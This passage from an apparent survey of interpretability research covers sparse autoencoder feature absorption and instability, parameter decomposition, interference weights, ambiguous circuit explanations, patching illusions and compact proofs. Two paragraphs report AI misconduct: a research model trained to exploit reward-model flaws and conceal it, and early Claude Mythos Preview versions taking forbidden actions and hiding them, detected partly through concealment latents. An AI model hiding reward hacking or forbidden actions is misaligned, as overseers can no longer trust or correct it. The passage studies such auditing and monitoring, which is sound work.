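They then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One latent in an early layer seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating this latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers removed that component, so the component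 had been carrying the first-letter information.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This matters for monitoring because someone might find that all the texts that activate a "deception" latent involve deception, yet not learn which kinds of deception fail to activate it.

### A different dictionary each time

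If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents on a layer of Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents.

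Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were readable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design, which is more stable.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, rising to 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. Yet reconstruction and probing performance were already close to the reference after 5 million.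 They varied the amount of data and not the random seed, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. But both studies found that SAEs with similar scores can contain largely different latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. Removing stable latents damaged both reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often.

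The unstable latents also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. Different SAEs may therefore capture the same information with different individual latents, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

This is reassuring about an SAE as a whole, but less so about the latents that a safety researcher might care about most. A latent for a rare kind of dangerous behaviour would have little effect on average prediction, so unstable latents could still be important even if their effect is small. GPT-2 is also a small model, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger ones.

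### Newer designs

Gerasimov and colleagues used their findings to build a more stable SAE. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as a normal SAE. This method makes the choice of latents more consistent, but it might discard rare features that only some runs find.

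Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, attack splitting by changing the units. Some features, such as the months of the year, need more than one dimension. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time to represent points on a circle, it needs 32 directions to keep the error below 10% of the radius, although two directions at right angles span the whole plane. In general, for a feature with d dimensions and at most k active latents, where k is less than d, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to

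(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the size of the feature and ε is the error allowed. Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that the usual sparsity penalty favours extra directions even when the dictionary already contains enough to represent the feature exactly.

Their design uses groups of directions and limits the number of active groups. In Mistral-7B, one group contained the complete ring of months, which an ordinary SAE had spread over many latents. The design also had less absorption than ordinary SAEs in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but it reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable, because reconstruction reveals little about the features.

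### Are imperfect features still useful?

An SAE can be useful without finding the true features, but it has to beat simpler methods, and it often doesn't when the task is to detect known concepts. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, did better than classifiers that used SAE latents. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools. This was an early step in the shift towards measurable tasks that Nanda, who leads the team, later described.

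*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes in conditions that might favor SAEs, such as scarce data or wrong labels. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

Defenders' best reply is that SAEs should not be judged against probes, because researchers can use an SAE to find candidate concepts that nobody thought to test. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend supervised methods for known concepts and see SAEs mainly as a tool for exploration. They advise researchers to treat the latents as one valid way of dividing up the activations, and to check by intervention that a latent has the effect its label implies.

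Anthropic tried such an exploration in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. This shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but the successful teams also had the training data, so it is unclear how much the SAEs added. The researchers had also planted the objective, so the usual doubts about model organisms apply.

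Anthropic has since used SAEs to study models that were not trained for an exercise. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that early versions of the model occasionally took forbidden actions and tried to hide them. Latents associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. SAEs are imperfect, but it is reasonable to use them as further evidence for what the transcripts already suggested. Inactive latents would have been much weaker evidence that the model was not hiding anything, because a more specific latent might have absorbed some cases of concealment and left the general latent inactive.

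## Can a model be taken apart through its weights?

A sparse autoencoder splits up a model's activations but doesn't explain the weights that produced them. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into a sum of components, aiming for the model to need only a few of them on any one input. A component can span multiple neurons and attention heads, so it could reveal a mechanism that no single neuron shows. The method has worked well on toy networks and has found interpretable components in a small language model, but the models that researchers have decomposed completely are still tiny compared with production models.

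### Components of a weight matrix

A weight matrix turns one list of activations into another. The simplest kind of matrix, a rank-one matrix, reads a single direction v in its input and writes a single direction u in its output:

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u

If the input has nothing along v, the output is zero. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

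For example, take three features that share two dimensions, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. The matrix that places them there has the rows

- 1, −0.5, −0.5
- 0, 0.87, −0.87

Each column matters only when its feature is present, so the natural split has three components, one per column. Standard factorisations can't produce this split because they give at most as many components as the matrix's rank, which is 2 here. Parameter decomposition allows more components than the rank, which is necessary if the network uses superposition.

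There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum, so the components have to meet further conditions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set out four aims:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Ablating the others, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
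- Each component is as simple as possible.

The ablation condition is the strictest. It rules out a decomposition that is just a lookup table, with a separate component for each training example that gives the right output when it is the only one switched on, plus one leftover component that makes the total equal the original weights. Each input needs only one component in this decomposition, but switching on components for other examples would make the output wrong. Under the ablation condition, components that cancel each other also count as needed. If one adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score.

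### Toy networks with known mechanisms

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was as large as the whole network, so it could span several layers. The method used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output, kept a fixed number of those with the largest estimated effects, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. A penalty favoured low-rank components.

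They first tried it on Elhage and colleagues' superposition network, where the right answer is one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarities of at least 0.996), both with five features in two dimensions and with 40 features in ten. But the components were 6% to 11% too small, and the two-dimensional case worked only after a special adjustment.

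Braun and colleagues next tested the method on a network they had designed. It had 50 neurons and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at a time. They called this compressed computation. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. Ablating half the components usually made little difference if the researchers spared the ones for the active inputs, and a large difference if they didn't. Some components also contained part of a second function. This happened more often when the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, although the components spanned both layers as intended.

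The method was impractical for larger models because every component took as much memory as the whole network. The results also depended heavily on how many components the method kept per input, and nobody knows the right number for a real model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They used rank-one components that each belong to a single matrix, leaving researchers to group them into larger mechanisms afterwards. A small extra network predicts each component's importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the component by

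m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0.2 can end up with anything from 20% to 100% of its strength. Training penalizes both high importance and changes in the network's output, so a component gets a low value only if the network can do without it.

On the superposition networks, the directions were now right to three decimal places and the sizes were within about 3%. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also added a matrix in the middle of the network that passes two activations on unchanged. The network uses this matrix on every input, so the right answer is two components that are always active. The new method found exactly two, although it had 20 available. The attribution-based method failed this test. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder could keep producing narrower features for such a layer,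 but with the new method, extra components would stop the total from matching the original weights.

### What does the compressed network compute?

The two methods gave different results for the compressed-computation network. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 components, one per function. For the matrix leading out of the neurons, the attribution-based method again found about 100 components, but the stochastic method found 50 that were all active together, which amounts to one large mechanism.

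Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the earlier answer came from keeping the wrong number of components. They are probably right, but they did not know beforehand which answer to expect. Their own method also moved towards the earlier answer when they penalized importance too strongly, but its reconstruction also got worse, which would have warned them. Researchers were using the methods under test to work out part of the network's ground truth, which was supposed to be known already.

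A more basic problem is the accidental mixing of inputs that, as Bhagat and colleagues found, gave this network its apparent advantage. The mixing arose because the network stored its inputs along random directions in the residual stream and read them back along the same directions, which overlapped slightly. To produce x + ReLU(x), the neurons therefore had to output

ReLU(x) + Mx

where M corrects for the overlaps. The trained neurons mostly read and wrote along about 50 directions that were prominent in M. Weights that the researchers derived from M alone, without any training on the task, beat the naive solution in a similar pattern, though they did not match the trained network's loss.

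The decompositions may still be accurate, because their components closely match how the trained network uses its neurons for each input, whatever those neurons compute. But the test no longer shows that the method can separate more non-linear functions than there are neurons. Braun and colleagues had suspected that their network differed from true computation in superposition, and chose a separate name to avoid confusion.

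Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's version, trained on the fourth power of the error, would be a better test. When they replaced the learned combinations of neurons with hand-designed ones, the loss rose by only about 10 to 20%, which suggests they understand the mechanism well enough to check a decomposition against it.

### A four-layer language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a whole language model for the first time. Random ablations rarely include the most damaging combination, so the researchers added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the ablations that change the output most. It can weaken only the components that the method has marked as unimportant. The researchers call the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition.

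They also penalized components that are active often, because a rank-one component can combine unrelated jobs. In some runs, a component had seemed to do one job when activations pointed along its read direction and another when they pointed the opposite way.

The model was a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The researchers decomposed every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to activations and back, 24 in total. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available components were in use, and an average of 205 of these, or about 2%, were active on each token.

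To measure how much of the model's ability the components captured, they compared its loss with the original model's loss at earlier points in its training:

| Components | Loss | Share of training at which the original had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
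| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 components that the method marks as important on a typical token perform about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they warn that such comparisons between models are rough. The 12% result is good by the standards of the field, but the active components leave out much of what the model learned later in training.

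After the adversary had spent 20 steps searching for harmful ablations, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original, where 0 means no difference. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. The third aim therefore holds fairly well for random ablations but fails for the worst ones.

The comparison with transcoders, which imitate MLP layers with sparse features, was more encouraging. When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers, their components lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. This was partly because the researchers had trained the components to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, the components no longer had a clear advantage, although the transcoders did worse than the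 components on objectives they had not been trained for.

The components were about as readable as transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored cases where a component's importance was below 0.1. They also showed little sign of feature splitting. When the researchers made eight times as many components available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above), while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

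### Attention across several heads

The method may be most useful for attention, which Anthropic's attribution graphs left unexplained. It splits an attention layer's query and key matrices into components, so that each attention score is a sum over pairs of one query component and one key component. A component can have weights in several heads.

In the second layer, a pair of components that were active on almost every token made the model attend to recent words. Ablating the query component sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it. One head contributed more to this attention than the others, and researchers using earlier methods would probably have labelled it the "previous-token head" and missed the rest.

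Another query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with two key components, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there", which helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there are". Most of this happens in one attention head, with a little in another. The mechanism is crude, since "is" sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Such errors make the explanation more believable, because a researcher inventing a plausible story would probably have described a neater mechanism.

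### Editing a component by hand

If a component carries out one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The researchers found a component that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked as intended, with limited effects elsewhere.

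Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard way to train a small correction to a weight matrix. A correction trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. They chose the emoticon task because the model had a few components devoted to it, so the result is weak evidence of how often such an edit would work. Still, they could predict what changing the component would do, and few explanations of language models have passed a test this direct.

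### If the network is only partly modular

Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If it did, they say, nobody could decompose it into separable parts. A penalty on active components would then either remove almost nothing or damage the output.

Their language model seems to lie in between. The components with an importance above zero reproduce much of its behaviour, but on their own they perform only as well as the model did after 12% of its training. Switching on all the others raises performance to the level the model had reached after 82%. Each of these other components contributes little on any one token, but their contributions add up. Han and colleagues found something similar in much larger models, where the most important neurons for a kind of task were fairly distinct and the less important ones were widely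 shared.

For example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six components that raise this to 0.90 when all the others are switched off. Four of them carry information from "princess" that the person is female, and the other two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. But when the adversary could switch the components outside these six partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

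A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 components, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.44. The researchers say the six components can produce "her" but can't suppress pathways that would predict other words. They did not try to explain all 150. The six-component account therefore describes part of the computation correctly, but far more of the model is involved.

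Partial modularity also makes it harder to combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the model's output on one prompt and another set explains its output on a second. If the ablation condition holds, switching on both sets should still give the right output on both prompts, and researchers could explain the whole model by combining such sets. But if the sets interfere with each other, each explanation holds only when all the other components are off, which is never the case in the original model.

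Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to ablation this requires. Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because even unused parts of a network slightly affect the output, and an adversary can combine many of these small effects. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations people would realistically make. That standard is sensible for editing a model, but it doesn't settle how fully the explanations together account for the whole model.

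### Connections that mean nothing

Interference also makes it harder to read a model's weights directly. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, points out that when features are in superposition, the connections between them are too. Some of the connections that a researcher calculates from the weights are then by-products of overlapping directions and serve no purpose. The note calls these interference weights.

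The three features in two dimensions give a simple example. Suppose a network stores them with W and reads them back with Wᵀ, and only has to return each feature unchanged. The connections from the stored features to the outputs are

WᵀW =

- 1, −0.5, −0.5
- −0.5, 1, −0.5
- −0.5, −0.5, 1

Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. Someone who read this matrix literally would conclude that every feature suppresses the other two. The −0.5 weights do affect the output, but the network would do at least as well without them.

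Here the useful weights are larger than the interference weights, so they are easy to tell apart. But in Anthropic's earlier study of a one-layer language model, the two kinds seemed to overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this in a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. In such networks, ignoring small weights would discard some useful connections and keep some meaningless ones.

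A more principled test is to remove each connection and see whether the loss rises. This is feasible for a toy network, but 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and Anthropic already trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features. Tests that need less computation, such as measuring a connection's average effect on real inputs, looked promising in the toy networks, but Olah and colleagues stress that these results are very preliminary.

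This is one reason Anthropic's attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time. On a single prompt most features are absent, so most interference weights have no effect. To understand a model's behaviour on every possible input, researchers would have to account for all the connections. Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle. They think it is probably safe to ignore these weights when studying a model's alignment, but say this needs serious scrutiny. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail).

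Olah and colleagues also question in the note whether weights add up in the way that parameter decomposition assumes. Suppose two features share one dimension with opposite signs, stored as x₁ − x₂, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the total would be 4 instead of 2. They suggest that shared weights may sometimes behave more like a maximum than a sum.

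One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but this is less natural when features share only some of their weights. The components in Bushnaq and colleagues' language model that had different functions for opposite signs seem to show the same kind of sharing. If such sharing is common in large models, there may be no set of components that adds up to the original weights and also gives each mechanism its own component.

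### Beyond small models

Most of these methods learn from the model's final output, so in a deep model the training signal has to pass back through many layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposes a more local method, activation-supported parameter decomposition. It trains something like a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and ties each feature to one rank-one component of a weight matrix, which switches on when the feature is active. The active components must together reproduce that matrix's output, so the training signal does not have to come from the end of the model.

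Cao and colleagues tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. A language model saw four examples that activated a component and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder-style version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
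| Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

They also removed the components most closely linked to a chosen feature. In Qwen-3-8B, the resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as the change from removing random components. For the adversarial method, the ratio was 0.9, no better than random.

The adversarial method was close to chance on the two larger models, even though it produced readable components in its own four-layer model. Cao and colleagues ran it on single matrices with fixed sparsity, which may not have suited a method designed for whole models. They did check that ignoring low importance values made little difference.

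The new method works on larger models partly because it has fewer requirements. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the components add up to the original weights and the one about ablations, because these had mixed or negative effects on their scores. But those scores measure whether components are readable and easy to edit, while the dropped requirements were meant to ensure that the components are really parts of the original network. Without them, the components can reproduce a matrix's output on ordinary text even if they don't match the matrix itself. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, so many of the doubts about transcoders apply here too.

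Researchers decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and used the result to study the indirect-object circuit. In attention heads whose roles were already known, they found components that matched those roles. In a head that helps stop the model from predicting the name that has already appeared twice, removing one pair of query and key components largely suppressed the expected attention pattern. These findings add detail to a known circuit but do not show that the method would have found the circuit unaided.

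Another way to reduce the computation is to decompose only the parts of a model that a particular question requires. Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a method for this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* because decomposing a large model completely would take vast amounts of computing power, with no guarantee of a useful result. They look for the components that process chosen inputs and leave everything else to one large component. They extracted a smaller model from a four-layer transformer that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

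Parameter decomposition is therefore further from working on production models than the other methods are. Lieberum and colleagues located parts of a circuit in Chinchilla, which is about a thousand times the size of Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, and Anthropic has trained sparse autoencoders on its production models. Cao and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a model with 8 billion parameters, but they analysed only one of its matrices. Analysing a single matrix can't show how components in different layers work together, and most of the mechanisms researchers want to explain depend on several layers.

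## Can an explanation pass its tests and still be wrong?

Most tests of an explanation check whether it reproduces a network's output, either on ordinary inputs or after an intervention. An explanation that passes may be one of many that fit, and it may fail on other inputs. Both problems occur even in toy networks, where researchers can study them exactly.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

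In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

An explanation has to specify where in the network a computation happens and what that part computes. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the location is unique by running every possible subset of the neurons and connections as its own network. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. To test whether the interpretation is unique, they looked for ways to read the neurons in each of the 85 as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found about 536 such readings per circuit on average, or over 45,000 explanations in total.

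A circuit from another network of the same size shows how one set of neurons can have so many readings. It has four hidden neurons, each with three levels of activation:

| Hidden neuron | Both inputs 0 | Exactly one input 1 | Both inputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | High | Middle | Low |
| Second | High | Middle | Low |
| Third | Middle | Low | High |
| Fourth | Middle | High | Low |

A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to count the middle level as either on or off. If it counts as on, the first neuron computes "the inputs are not both 1". If it counts as off, the same neuron computes "neither input is 1". The choice also affects the explanation of the last step:

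- If the third neuron's middle level counts as on, that neuron is on whenever the inputs are equal. The output could then be its opposite, with the fourth neuron playing no part.
- If the fourth neuron's middle level counts as off, that neuron is on only when the inputs differ. The output could then be a copy of it, with the third neuron playing no part.

All 24 readings of this circuit give the right answer on all four inputs. Patching the fourth neuron should rule out at least one of the two accounts above, since only the second predicts an effect, but patching doesn't always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues also took two formulas for XOR and searched the first network for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. The test was whether copying those neurons' activations between inputs changed the output as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly,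 and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Many of the 85 circuits may share a core and differ only in harmless extra connections. A description with three levels instead of two would also remove much of the ambiguity in the example. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for all of a network's internal states. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

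The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. That is mildly encouraging for production models, which have to use their neurons for many things. Méloux and colleagues couldn't list the circuits of a large network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of one trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

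### One task, many attention patterns

Networks that solve the same task can also work in different ways, as the clock and pizza algorithms showed for addition. Wen, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) using bracket languages, which consist of strings such as "([])" in which every bracket must close in the right order. A programmer would track the open brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its closing bracket appears. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do something similar by attending to the last unclosed bracket.

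Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need this pattern. Matched brackets only have to cancel, so that after "([]", for example, only the "(" influences what comes next. Even a head that attends equally to every position can do this, if "[" adds something to the total and "]" subtracts it. The total then records which brackets are still open and how deeply they are nested, and later neurons can pick out the innermost open bracket.

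Training also produced a wide range of attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained transformers from 40 random starting points, and in their experiments the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. On a sample string, the average difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed what the first layer computes, so a more constrained design can make the solutions more alike. Their criticism applies to methods that examine one head or weight matrix in isolation, and they say it does not contradict work on whole circuits.

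### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before explaining it. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, kept only the directions in which activations varied most in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such simplified models still match the original on unfamiliar inputs.

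Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, then simplified the model by reducing the second attention head's queries and keys to four dimensions. On bracket arrangements seen in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled them.

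A different simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original well except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better.

They found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap involved a head that behaves like an induction head. When the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so a test on new inputs can also miss the problem.

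One likely cause is that a feature can matter a lot while explaining little of the variation in activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but the hard one stayed at chance unless at least four directions were kept.

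Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified only one part at a time, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) provides related evidence from larger models. It found that paraphrasing a sentence often changed which sparse autoencoder or transcoder features were most active in five families of open language models. Some of these changes may be accurate, because rewording can also change what the model itself does.

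### The dispute over patching a direction

Activation patching tests causes directly, so it might seem safer than simplification. But patching one direction instead of a whole component can create an effect that the network does not normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that returns its input x unchanged. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

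y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the first two neurons, copying from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. To match the x = 5 run, the first neuron should rise by 4 and the second should stay the same, but a patch along this direction changes both equally, so each rises by 2. The activations change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, but the patch worked only by activating a normally silent neuron.

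Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry the order of the names, and patching it removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, patching removed only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, much as partly random sparse autoencoders can score well. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with an effect of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

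In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to the third neuron in the toy network, which does carry the input. After the removal, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

This counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the direction shorter after they remove part of it. If they rescaled it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output would be 5 again. But the misleading direction would then also give 5, because in both cases only the direction that the output depends on is left. The toy network is too small for the rescaled test to distinguish the two directions.

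Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they see as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task like this, so moving the scores nearly halfway is a large effect for one component. Both teams found that patching the residual-stream direction works, changing the answer in roughly 70% to 75% of cases.

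Makelov and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from swapping all of a layer's activations. If this doesn't weaken the right answer, the layer is probably not where the model normally stores the order of the names. Their toy example is less decisive, as they acknowledge, because rotating its hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the genuine one.

### Harder tests

One way to make a test stricter is to search for the most damaging ablations, as adversarial parameter decomposition does. Another is to use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour on inputs that differ from those used to build it, such as more deeply nested brackets or, in Chinchilla's case, random letters. The first can miss a failure if the search is too weak, and the second can miss one if nobody thinks of the right input.

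A proof of a network's accuracy covers every input, and for a small network anyone can produce one by running it on all possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by whether it makes a shorter proof possible. The shorter proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out, which amounts to ablating those parts with the most harmful values they could take.

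Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers (adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4) and copies the number it attends to.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, but knowing the network's structure makes many checks unnecessary. Take the input 5, 9, 40, 12. The proof only has to check sequences made up of 40, 12 and 5, and sequences made up of 40, 12 and 9. If the network answers 40 on all of them, it must also do so when 5 and 9 appear together, because attention takes a weighted average. Shorter proofs also use the explanation of how the head chooses what to attend to, and so avoid checking every set of three numbers. The average results were:

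| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' true accuracy was 99.9%, almost 30 percentage points higher than the shortest of these proofs guaranteed. Without a technique for combining the worst cases more carefully, that proof guaranteed only 34.9%. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity.

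Later work used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Researchers had disagreed about how small networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned its own explanation and an earlier one into proofs, and its own explanation gave a better guarantee with a shorter proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found a gap in the best-known explanation of a toy network. It argues that Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues described what the MLP does only by evaluating it on every input, which explains nothing about how it works. It proposes that the MLP approximates an integral.

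Compact proofs are hard to use on larger models, mainly because small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the error by orders of magnitude, and the proof gave no useful guarantee. A deep model has far more places where errors can accumulate. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical cases might avoid the problem. Researchers also have to write the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck. It proposes basing proofs on crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share features across layers. Finally, a proof of accuracy needs a formal definition of the right answer, which doesn't exist for most of what a language model does.

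### When do two networks share an explanation?

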